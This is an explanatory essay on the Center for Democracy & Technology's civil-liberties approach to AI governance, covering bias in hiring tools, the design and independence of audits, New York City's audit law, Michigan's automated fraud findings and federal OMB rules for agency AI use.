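# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology's civil-liberties agenda for AI governance

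## What CDT is and how it reasons from rights to AI policy

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. It is based in Washington, D.C., and has an office in Brussels. Jerry Berman, a former director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, founded it with four colleagues in December 1994. For most of its history, CDT worked on internet policy, especially online speech, encryption, government surveillance and consumer privacy. Alexandra Reeve Givens has been its chief executive since 2020.

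*Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (Givens, 2026), a written statement given to the House Committee on Education and Workforce on January 14, describes how CDT works. CDT does original research, advises federal and state policymakers, writes guides for workers and school administrators, lobbies companies directly, and files briefs in court cases. It has polled students, parents, and teachers across the country for six years. In 2023 it added an AI Governance Lab, which studies how companies build and test AI systems and advises developers on protecting users. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *CDT AI Governance Leadership Team and Lab Advisory Committee* lists Miranda Bogen as the Lab's founding director and includes Deb Raji of the Mozilla Foundation and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face among its outside advisers.

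### Funding and the question of independence

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Financials* page, which CDT updated in July 2025, puts its US income for 2024 at $10.5 million. Foundations supplied 56% of that, corporations 24%, events 10%, court settlements and other sources 7%, and individuals 3%. Google, Meta, the Ford Foundation, the Knight Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative each gave $500,000 or more. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. These figures are unaudited. CDT's tax filing for the same year, on ProPublica's *Center For Democracy And Technology* page, shows revenue of $11.3 million and expenses of $8.8 million.

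Several of these donors build or sell the systems that CDT wants to see regulated, and critics argue that their money affects its positions. The Intercept (2019) made this charge about a draft federal privacy bill that CDT had circulated. The bill would have overridden California's new consumer privacy law and an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face data. The California law let consumers opt out of some data practices and, in some circumstances, sue, but CDT's draft gave them neither right. Amazon, Verizon and Google were each giving CDT more than $200,000 at the time. Jeff Chester, the president of a privacy group that took no corporate money, called such gifts "basically lobbying dollars".

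CDT answered that its bill protected privacy better than California's did, and that it kept "clear lines between funding and policy positions". Its financial page also says that donors have no influence over its projects or the content of its reports. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, so CDT's record is probably better evidence. On AI, the record includes at least one clear break with its donors. *CDT's Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an email to supporters, describes CDT's campaign against a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, including a letter to Senate leaders that it sent with more than 140 other groups. Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI all gave money to CDT in 2024, and the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, reports that all six are pushing for a federal law that would block state AI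 laws.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that donors buy CDT's positions. It doesn't settle whether company money affects which subjects CDT takes up, or how hard it presses a company it also advises. Companies may also give more than the 24% corporate share, because some of the events income probably comes from them. According to The Intercept, Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sponsored CDT's annual gala in 2019 in exchange for a $35,000 donation.

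### Rights as the starting point

Civil rights protect people from unequal treatment based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. In the United States they bind private employers, landlords and lenders as well as governments. Civil liberties are freedoms, such as free speech, privacy and due process, that a government may not take away without strong justification. Due process means, roughly, that a person gets notice and a fair chance to respond before an official decision takes away something important to them.

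CDT takes a rights-based approach to AI, judging a system first by its effect on these protected interests. Even if a hiring tool could save an employer a lot of money, CDT would first ask whether the tool treats applicants equally and whether a rejected applicant can find out what happened. This approach gives more weight to how a system is used than to how advanced it is. In comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2023) applied its recommendations to simple automated processes as well as to AI, because simple processes can also produce inaccurate or unfair outcomes.

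CDT is most concerned about the use of AI in consequential decisions, which materially affect a person's access to work, housing, credit, education, health care or public services. In these settings its reasoning relies heavily on the legal concept of disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, and no real need justifies it. The result does not have to be intended, unlike in disparate treatment, where an employer treats people differently because of the protected characteristic itself.

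Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and take a timed computer game, and 60 of the men pass but only 30 of the women. The women's pass rate is half the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is evidence of a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the game by showing that it measures something the job requires, and most of the legal argument is about this question. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying another test that the employer refused to use, and that would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer women.

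### How a hiring tool turns past decisions into a score

Many hiring tools are built from an employer's own hiring data. The vendor collects past applicants' résumés, records of whom the employer hired, and sometimes employee performance ratings. A computer model then finds the features most common among the successful people and gives them weight. It scores each new résumé by how closely it matches that pattern, and the employer may look only at the highest-scoring ones.

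Givens warns that the pattern includes whatever the earlier managers happened to prefer. The model may give higher scores for keywords that were common in successful applications, even if they have nothing to do with the job, and lower scores for gaps in employment. Because these gaps often reflect childcare or medical leave, the penalty will tend to fall on women and people with health conditions. Deleting the columns for sex and disability does little to prevent this when another feature carries much of the same information.

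Some direct evidence supports this. Luria, Scherer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Glazko and colleagues in which résumé sorters using OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked résumés lower if they listed awards or activities that suggested a disability. Givens cites the same finding and adds that the résumés were otherwise identical. The experiment is a fairly clean test of bias in one model, but it doesn't establish how often employers' actual tools behave this way.

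Two other examples in her testimony are more vivid but support narrower conclusions. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The company's screening tool had automatically rejected applicants over 55 or 60. Because the tool's rule used age itself, this was disparate treatment by software, and it is not evidence about patterns that a model picks up from past hiring. But the case shows that existing law can apply to an automated decision once someone has discovered it.

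In the other example, a researcher answered an English-language video interview in German. The tool still rated her a 73% personality match for the job, and a psychologist working with the company said the AI had inferred personality traits from her voice. This was one person's trial, and it is hard to know how good 73% was without other candidates' scores. But a tool that can give a favorable score to answers in the wrong language is evidently not basing that score on what the candidate said. This is first a problem of validity, or whether a test measures what its maker claims, and it harms the employer as well as the applicant. It becomes a civil rights problem if the voice features behind the score vary with disability, sex or national origin.

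Vendors respond that human recruiters are also biased, and that a tool that scores everyone by the same method could reduce the bias. This is a serious objection, and the examples above don't answer it because none compares a tool with the recruiters it replaced. CDT's argument depends less on whether software is worse than human recruiters and more on whether applicants have fewer ways to challenge it.

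Applicants often don't know that a tool assessed them. Those who do can rarely see which data it used, so they can't correct an error or ask for a different test. Proving disparate impact is even harder, because it requires pass rates for whole groups of applicants, and the employer or the vendor holds those records. CDT's 2023 comments add that the same lack of information hampers regulators. Human review may not catch the mistakes either. Givens cites a 2024 survey of business leaders in which seven in ten said they would let AI reject candidates without human oversight.

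### What disabled applicants experienced

CDT has also studied these tools from the applicant's side. *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), a report by CDT with the worker organization Coworker.org and the American Association of People with Disabilities, describes a study of 17 disabled people. Eleven had sought or were likely to seek hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, each attempted up to eight simulated hiring assessments over two sessions, then gave an hour-long interview. The assessments included personality tests, cognitive games, an emotional intelligence test and a video interview in which AI classified facial expressions.

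Nine of the 17 participants could not complete at least one assessment because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. The worst results came from an arithmetic game in which equations moved around the screen. Seven participants could not finish it, nine scored below the fifth percentile, and one did better. Most blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers, which read a page aloud, could not interpret the assessments. One blind participant got through a balloon-inflating game by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, a technique many screen reader users would not know. One of the two test platforms offered 25% extra time as its only accommodation, and the other offered none.

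The video interview also produced odd results. Fourteen people recorded nine answers each, and the software labeled only two of the 126 answers "happy". Both came from the same person, whose other seven answers it labeled "disgust". A participant whose face had been severely injured by a shotgun blast pointed out that they could not really smile or frown.

Participants generally thought the assessments failed to measure skills relevant to a job. One said it felt like a test of "how disabled are you?" A lawyer with a brain injury, who scored in the fourth percentile on one game, objected that the score misrepresented the abilities of someone who takes depositions, appears in court and argues motions. But some participants liked being able to take a test at home and prepare their answers, and a few thought the assessments could reduce bias where a disability didn't affect performance.

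The study also identified a legal difficulty. Federal law bars employers from asking about disability before making a conditional job offer. Yet an applicant who asks for an accommodation reveals a disability, and one who doesn't ask may reveal it through a low score or lose the job.

Luria and colleagues state that their findings do not generalize to disabled people as a whole. They used platforms on which job seekers practice, could not confirm that employers buy identical tests, and did not know how employers use the scores. The study also had no comparison group of non-disabled people taking the same assessments under the same conditions. This matters most for the facial analysis, since the software might label nearly everyone "neutral" or "angry". The study is strong evidence that specific barriers exist, such as a game that a screen reader cannot read, but it does not measure how many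 disabled applicants lose jobs because of them.

### What the law covers, and what changed in 2025

Much of this conduct is already illegal if someone can prove it, and none of the statutes described here makes an exception for software. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it covers disparate impact. A separate statute protects workers aged 40 and over. For disability, the law article *Screened Out Onscreen* points to Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act, and argues that biased screening of video interviews and applications can violate Title I.

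Federal agencies had begun to explain how these laws apply to AI. The EEOC started an initiative on the subject in 2021. The EEOC and the Department of Justice issued guidance on disability discrimination in 2022, and the EEOC issued guidance on Title VII in 2023. The Department of Labor published advice to employers in 2024. In 2025 these documents became unavailable on the agencies' websites, as Givens told the committee. Employers have the same legal duties as before, but they have lost an official explanation of how to meet them.

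In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, and so works against the equal treatment of individuals. Defenders of the doctrine reply that an employer can usually keep a test that measures ability to do the job, even if pass rates differ.

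The order could not change Title VII, and rejected applicants can still sue. The EEOC can also still bring cases like iTutorGroup, where the rule named a protected characteristic. But a model that penalizes employment gaps uses no such rule and may involve no intent to discriminate, so disparate impact is the natural legal claim against it. An agency can demand an employer's records, but an applicant who doesn't know that a tool was involved has little basis for starting a case. This is why CDT pairs its call for a functioning EEOC with proposals for new laws on notice, explanation and testing.

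### Present harms and catastrophic risk

CDT gives most of its attention to AI systems already in use, such as hiring tools, benefit systems and police software. It explained this choice in its 2023 comments to the White House, which said that common accounts of AI risk emphasize the replacement of workers and new threats to national security. CDT called these concerns important but said that the government "must also focus on the current harms" from systems that people deal with every day. It reserved its call for urgent action for those systems. A footnote to the passage cites an article in The Atlantic titled "AI Isn't Omnipotent. It's Janky."

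The passage does not mention human extinction or the loss of control over AI, which some people consider the gravest dangers. A few weeks earlier, hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. From that position, CDT's priorities look mistaken. An unfair job rejection does real damage, but a court can order compensation and an employer can replace the tool. Extinction is irreversible, so even a small probability of it may deserve more of a regulator's limited time. A government also cannot wait for documented cases of extinction, as it can with unfair hiring. Models have become far more capable since 2023, which makes the objection harder to dismiss.

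CDT's comments can be used to defend its focus on present harms. These harms fall on identifiable people, many of whom already face discrimination, while the probability of catastrophe is disputed. The institutions CDT asked for would also help with both problems. It wanted independent audits to cover safety and security as well as discrimination and privacy, and it suggested a White House AI office modeled on the Office of the National Cyber Director, which may have up to 75 staff. The Lab's later work has also dealt more with the most advanced models. According to the 2025 email, CDT has pressed for more visibility into AI safety training so that outside experts can understand how new models are trained to keep people safe.

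The strength of this reply depends on how much the two kinds of work overlap. Outside access to a company's safety tests would help with both. But comparing pass rates for a hiring tool would not reveal whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Answering that question requires different tests and different expertise.

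## How CDT thinks AI systems should be audited

An audit examines an AI system or its maker against a question or standard, and the auditor usually has some independence from the maker. People also use the word much more loosely. In a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen recalled that one of the first questions she heard after starting CDT's AI Governance Lab was what an audit is. Without a clear answer, she said, legislators risk passing laws that only appear to achieve their goals.

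Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, classifies these exercises first by purpose and then along two axes, scope of inquiry (how broad the question is) and degree of independence (how free the assessor is of the developer's control).

Bogen sorts the purposes into four groups. "Inform" covers finding out how a system behaves and what risks it poses. "Evaluate" covers judging whether the system or a safeguard on it is good enough. "Communicate" covers making the results clear to outsiders such as customers and regulators. "Change" covers getting a company to act, for example by keeping a product off the market until it passes a test or by giving a regulator evidence for a lawsuit.

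Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, requires different methods for different purposes. A company looking for unforeseen harms needs a wide range of testers who can try whatever they like. To find out whether one safeguard works, it may need specialists, a fixed procedure and a definition of failure. A company could satisfy a law that simply requires red-teaming by doing either.

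### Broad questions and narrow ones

Applied to a hiring tool, the four scopes of inquiry might look like this:

| Scope | Example question | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | How might this tool harm applicants? | Harms that nobody predicted | Subjects the assessor would rather avoid; results are hard to verify or compare |
| Structured | Which harms on an agreed list could it cause? | Known risks that the developer overlooked | Harms that are not on the list |
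| Focused | How does it affect disabled applicants? | Causes and context, from several kinds of evidence | Parts of the problem, because no standard method exists |
| Specific | Is its impact ratio at least 0.8? | A result to compare with a threshold or another system | Everything outside the chosen measure |

Under this scheme, CDT's study of 17 disabled applicants was a focused inquiry. It could show that a screen reader failed on a particular game and how the applicant coped, but not how often such failures occur across the industry.

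Narrow questions are better for getting a company to act. In the Gender Shades project, researchers compared the error rates of commercial gender-recognition software across combinations of gender and skin tone. Three major providers then substantially reduced the gaps. Bogen still warns against choosing a metric too early, because a developer may then focus on improving the number and neglect the underlying problem.

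### Who controls the assessment

On the second axis, Bogen asks whether the developer controls which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor can ask and what the assessor can publish. She also asks whether the assessor hopes to keep working with the developer or with similar companies.

In audits with low independence, companies mostly assess themselves. Their staff know the system, can question colleagues and test a product before launch. But they can also pick the tests most likely to go well, and company lawyers may discourage them from writing down bad results. Bogen cites research that found companies often fail to act on negative findings from their own evaluations.

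Moderately independent audits are usually done by an outsider under contract, and the terms of the contract matter a great deal. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue released ORCAA's report only to readers who accepted a legal agreement, and the report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Pymetrics, another hiring company, worked with academics who published their contract, audit protocol and budget. Pymetrics paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and it could not edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticized that audit for an apparent conflict of interest.

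Highly independent assessors, such as journalists, academics and advocacy groups, can ask and publish what they like. But they usually see only the public version of a product, after its release, and may not notice when the company changes it. They could also miss that a system relies on stereotypes if it passes a statistical test for bias and its outputs don't reveal them.

Access and independence therefore tend to conflict, because companies can attach conditions to the access they grant. Legal compulsion can ease the conflict. When Meta settled a federal housing discrimination case in 2022, it had to hire an outside reviewer to check its reports on its ad delivery system. The government could ask a court to replace Meta's candidate. The settlement also listed what Meta had to hand over and let the parties take disputes to the court.

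Since every position on the two axes misses some problems, CDT wants several kinds of assessment that inform one another. Open-ended work can find a harm that no metric covers, and researchers can then design a test for it. Outside auditors can use internal records as a starting point and find what the internal team missed. CDT also wants assessments before release and in actual use, because testing a model on its own may poorly predict what happens when people rely on it.

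### A bias audit in numbers

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. The tool would have to select 40 applicants from the second group to reach 0.8.

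The ratio doesn't reflect sample size. If the tool selected 5 of 10 people in one group and 3 of 10 in the other, the ratio would again be 0.6, but picking eight of those 20 people at random would produce a gap at least that wide about two times in three. With the original 200 applicants, random picking would do so less than one time in a hundred. The ratio also doesn't show the gap in percentage points, since selection rates of 5% and 3% would also give 0.6.

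The ratio also can't show whether a tool works well. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 may measure something the job requires, while one that chose applicants by lottery would usually score close to 1 in a large pool. The ratio also doesn't show how human recruiters would have treated the same people, a comparison that vendors say favors software. And an audit by race and sex would not detect the barriers that disabled applicants faced in CDT's study.

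### The data that a bias audit needs

An auditor can't calculate selection rates by group without knowing, or estimating, who belongs to each group. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, Bogen (2024) weighs ways to get this information and reports that experts strongly recommend asking people directly. US employers have to give applicants a chance to report their demographic group, but answering is optional and response rates tend to be low. Some communities decline more often than others, often because earlier data collection harmed them, and these differences in response rates can distort the results.

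Many lenders, health care providers and government agencies infer race instead. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their location. In Bogen's example, one surname and zip code give a 73% chance that a person is white, 22% Black, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1% Hispanic. An analyst can use those probabilities directly or assign each person to the most likely group if its probability passes a cutoff. With a 50% cutoff, every Black applicant with that surname and zip code counts as white. If a hiring tool rejects Black applicants more often, this mistake can make the measured disparity smaller than the real one. In other data, inference errors can exaggerate the disparity.

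Even an accurate inference about someone is dangerous, because it can expose something they have chosen to keep private. Bogen considers inferring sexual orientation, gender identity and some disabilities highly problematic, even to detect bias.

Other methods avoid labeling real people. An auditor can compare outcomes across zip codes, or give a résumé scanner fictional applicants whose names are common in different communities. These tests raise fewer privacy concerns but have a narrower scope. A disparity between majority-Black and majority-white zip codes suggests racial bias, but it does not show how the tool treats Black applicants.

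Bogen concludes that companies should test even when they lack demographic data, but should not collect data carelessly in order to do so. She recommends asking affected communities how to handle the data, keeping inferred data separate from ordinary records, and using it only for statistics about groups. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the path between bias testing and privacy law "narrow but passable" and notes that some privacy laws make no exception for such tests. Bogen discloses that she used to work at Meta, including on some of the measurement projects she describes.

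### New York City's test of mandatory audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year, post the results and notify applicants. The audits report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which makes them a specific inquiry on CDT's first axis.

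*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers responded in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

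These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so if two companies use the same software, only the one that says it relies heavily on the score has to publish an audit. An employer that has posted nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

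Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a discrimination case under federal law. The study puts the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the city's law at $547,500 a year, but a federal case can cost much more.

The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. The audited tools could still be fair, but several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The audits also omitted 20% of the ratios, because the rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, such as a group of 19 in a pool of 1,000 applicants. Most of the omitted ratios concerned Indigenous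 groups.

The study's sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans toward professional jobs. Because the students did not submit applications, they would have missed any notice that employers sent afterwards. But later evidence also points to weak enforcement. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller's criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

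CDT's scheme explains part of this failure. The law requires auditors to have no financial interest in the employer, and Bogen cites this rule when discussing high independence. Yet employers control which tools an auditor examines and, in practice, whether the public sees the findings. By Bogen's criteria, that makes the audits much less independent than the rule suggests. Neither axis of the scheme, however, records how many companies undergo an audit at all. *Null Compliance* recommends extending the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This change would require more companies to undergo audits.

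### A transparency test for education products

In November 2025, CDT's *Opening the Book* rated the public information of more than 100 companies that sell AI products to schools. Its rubric has eight elements of transparency, including whether a company explains who makes decisions about its systems and data, and whether its information is in one prominent place and in plain language. The average score was 4 out of 16. Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* (2025) reports that CDT wants school officials to use the rubric to decide what to demand before they buy.

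In the terms of *Assessing AI*, this is a structured inquiry with high independence. CDT needed no cooperation from the companies, and a company that published nothing about its product had clearly failed to be transparent. Missing audits in New York are harder to interpret, because an employer that posts none may have obeyed the law.

However, the rubric measures disclosure, so a company could score well by describing a poor product thoroughly. Another might share detailed test results privately with school districts and get no credit for them. A low score gives a school good reason to ask the vendor for more information, but it is not evidence that the product harms students.

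### Outside evaluators at AI companies

In *Assessing AI*, Bogen also applied the independence axis to tests of the most advanced AI models. She discussed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, under low independence. METR itself had said that its work with AI companies should not count as meaningful oversight. Bogen classed the US AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as moderately independent because too little was public about their terms.

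METR's access has since grown. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and the raw text of the models' reasoning. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results.

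For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to two versions of the model, the raw text of its reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire from the earlier exercise. METR disclosed the approval requirement in a note at the top of its post. For the earlier report, METR published a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report.

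Under Bogen's criteria, the June evaluation would probably rank between low and moderate in independence, though this is not a verdict from CDT. METR is a separate organization, but it needed OpenAI's approval to publish, whereas pymetrics had largely given up control over its auditors' findings. The earlier report probably ranks somewhat higher, because METR told readers whether redactions had affected its conclusions. In both cases METR had an interest in staying on good terms with the companies, since it needed access to do the same work. Neither exercise came from a court or regulator, unlike Meta's reviewer, so the companies could presumably decline to take part again.

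### Cost and false assurance

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it used outside assessments partly to build trust. Critics worry that audits can create unearned trust in a product. A company can choose a flattering measure, pass the test and advertise the result.

Bogen acknowledges that audits can also be expensive if companies pay outside experts properly, and that smaller companies face harder choices about where to spend. An open-ended assessment may take money away from fixing problems a company already knows about. A careful review can still end without an answer. The lending company Upstart and its outside monitor tried to establish whether an equally accurate model with less disparate impact was available, but they reached an impasse over how to account for statistical uncertainty.

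CDT proposes stricter rules for audits to prevent false assurance. Bogen wants auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they tested. For specific tests, they should decide in advance what result would be a concern, so that nobody can explain away a bad one. Their pay should not depend on what they find. She also wants policymakers to push companies to fix the problems that audits reveal, so that a company can't defend itself merely by pointing to a completed assessment.

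These rules would make a published audit more trustworthy, but they could also make companies less willing to have one. If a company must pay for repairs after a bad result, it has another reason to avoid an audit. New York's experience suggests that the rules would need a clear duty to audit and a regulator that checks compliance.

CDT addresses cost less fully. It proposes public funding for independent assessors, which would help academics and community groups more than a small vendor that must pay for its own audit. Using several kinds of assessment also raises the cost. Bogen's advice to match each assessment to a defined goal could limit the expense, since not every product needs the full range. Local Law 144 makes a basic distinction of this kind by covering tools that help decide who advances but not software that only schedules interviews.

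## AI in government and public schools

One reason to hold public bodies to a stricter standard than companies is that people often have no alternative to them. A job applicant who distrusts one employer's screening software can apply elsewhere, but a person claiming unemployment benefits can't choose a different state agency. Few people can choose their police force, and many families can't change schools without moving or paying fees. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report on schools, describes CDT's project on government technology as promoting "transparent and accountable oversight" along with privacy and civil rights.

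The other reason is due process, which the Constitution requires of governments but not of private employers. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) gave public school students facing suspension a right to notice and a chance to tell their side. Software can defeat both protections if nobody can explain its output well enough for the person to rebut it.

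### How Michigan accused claimants of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It compared the earnings claimants reported with employers' records, which often covered a full quarter. MiDAS could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job, and claimed $300 a week in unemployment benefits for the other eight. She truthfully reported no earnings for those eight weeks, but the averaged record showed $500 in each.

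MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the claimant did not reply, the system could record a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the file. The claimant then owed the overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount. The woman in this example would owe $12,000 for $2,400 in benefits, before interest. Michigan collected such debts by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

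A state review of about 22,000 fully automated findings later concluded that 93% were wrong. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for due process violations, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The averaging and the treatment of missed deadlines followed simple rules, not an advanced model, so the case supports CDT's view that safeguards should cover simple automated systems too.

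### The federal safeguards

The main federal rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies' spending and management. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), set them out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. It covers AI that agencies buy or build, but not AI in national security systems.

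An agency first decides whether a use of AI is high-impact, meaning that the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a human makes the final decision. The memo presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including deciding who gets benefits, detecting fraud in government services, matching faces for law enforcement and assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

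Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency has to test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. An agency without access to the code or data can instead test the system by querying it and studying its outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

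Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected by its decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The agency must also let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

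The chief AI officer can make two exceptions. The officer can approve a small, temporary pilot without the full set of practices, and can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

These rules would have done little for the claimants in Michigan. They bind only federal agencies, and their definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. They give the public no enforceable rights and include no general duty to tell people that AI played a part in a decision. A reviewer who works for the agency also has low independence by Bogen's criteria.

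M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a 2024 Biden administration memo with separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety. The older memo told agencies to notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions and to look for algorithmic discrimination. Much of the rest survived, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses the similarities. But the Federation of American Scientists argues that the new memo gives agencies more discretion, which makes consistent implementation harder. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found that agencies' plans for high-impact uses varied widely.

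### What agencies reported

Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses each year. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports 3,611 active or planned uses in the 2025 inventory. It puts the growth since the last Biden inventory at 70%, while other reports put it at 105%. The difference probably comes from the starting point, since the 2024 inventory listed 1,757 uses at first and 2,133 after later additions. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, about one in eight, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

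The total is a poor measure of how much the government relies on AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify that they used common commercial products instead of listing each use, unless a use was high-impact. The total also counts a tool that sorts one office's documents the same as one that screens millions of claims.

In April 2026, Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at CDT, published a review of the memo's first year. CDT (2026) summarized the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice" and said agencies were adopting AI rapidly, often with fewer resources and under unclear requirements and ideological pressures.

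For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, published the same month, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and checked their inventories.

| Agency | What FedScoop found |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Compliance information for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or returned to pre-deployment |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring rules unfinished and no completed independent review |
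| State | One high-impact use retired; no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One records system reclassified as not high-impact; one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Two deployed uses, including Microsoft Copilot tools, reclassified as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory and no response to FedScoop |

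The four withdrawals at Veterans Affairs suggest the deadline had some effect. The reclassifications are harder to judge. An office assistant such as Copilot may well not be a principal basis for any decision about a person's rights, but agencies make that judgment about their own systems, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether the city's audit law covers them. Agencies at least have to record their reasons when a use is on the presumed list.

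Waivers were rare, though FedScoop described one in use at the Department of Energy for a tool the department did not class as high-impact. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that more waivers could appear and might indicate how well the safeguards were working. He was unsympathetic to late agencies because the Biden memo had called for similar practices since March 2024. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had known of the deadline for a year.

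GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditing agency, concluded that OMB's guidance does not fully address the major privacy risks of AI, so even full compliance would leave gaps. EPIC's *Government AI Use* page records that in August 2026 CDT and three other groups urged the government's purchasing agency to drop newer "unbiased AI" requirements, which they considered ill-defined, from contracts.

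### The case for faster adoption

The administration argues that agencies have been too slow to use AI. In its announcement of the OMB policies, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed a "widening gap" in adoption on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules. M-25-21 calls for safeguards proportionate to risk and says AI can improve services and reduce costs.

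Delays can hurt the people CDT wants to protect. A claimant who waits months for a correct decision may miss rent. Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and a tool that works could find disease sooner. A fair assessment therefore compares an AI tool with the agency's existing process, and M-25-21 requires impact assessments to include that comparison.

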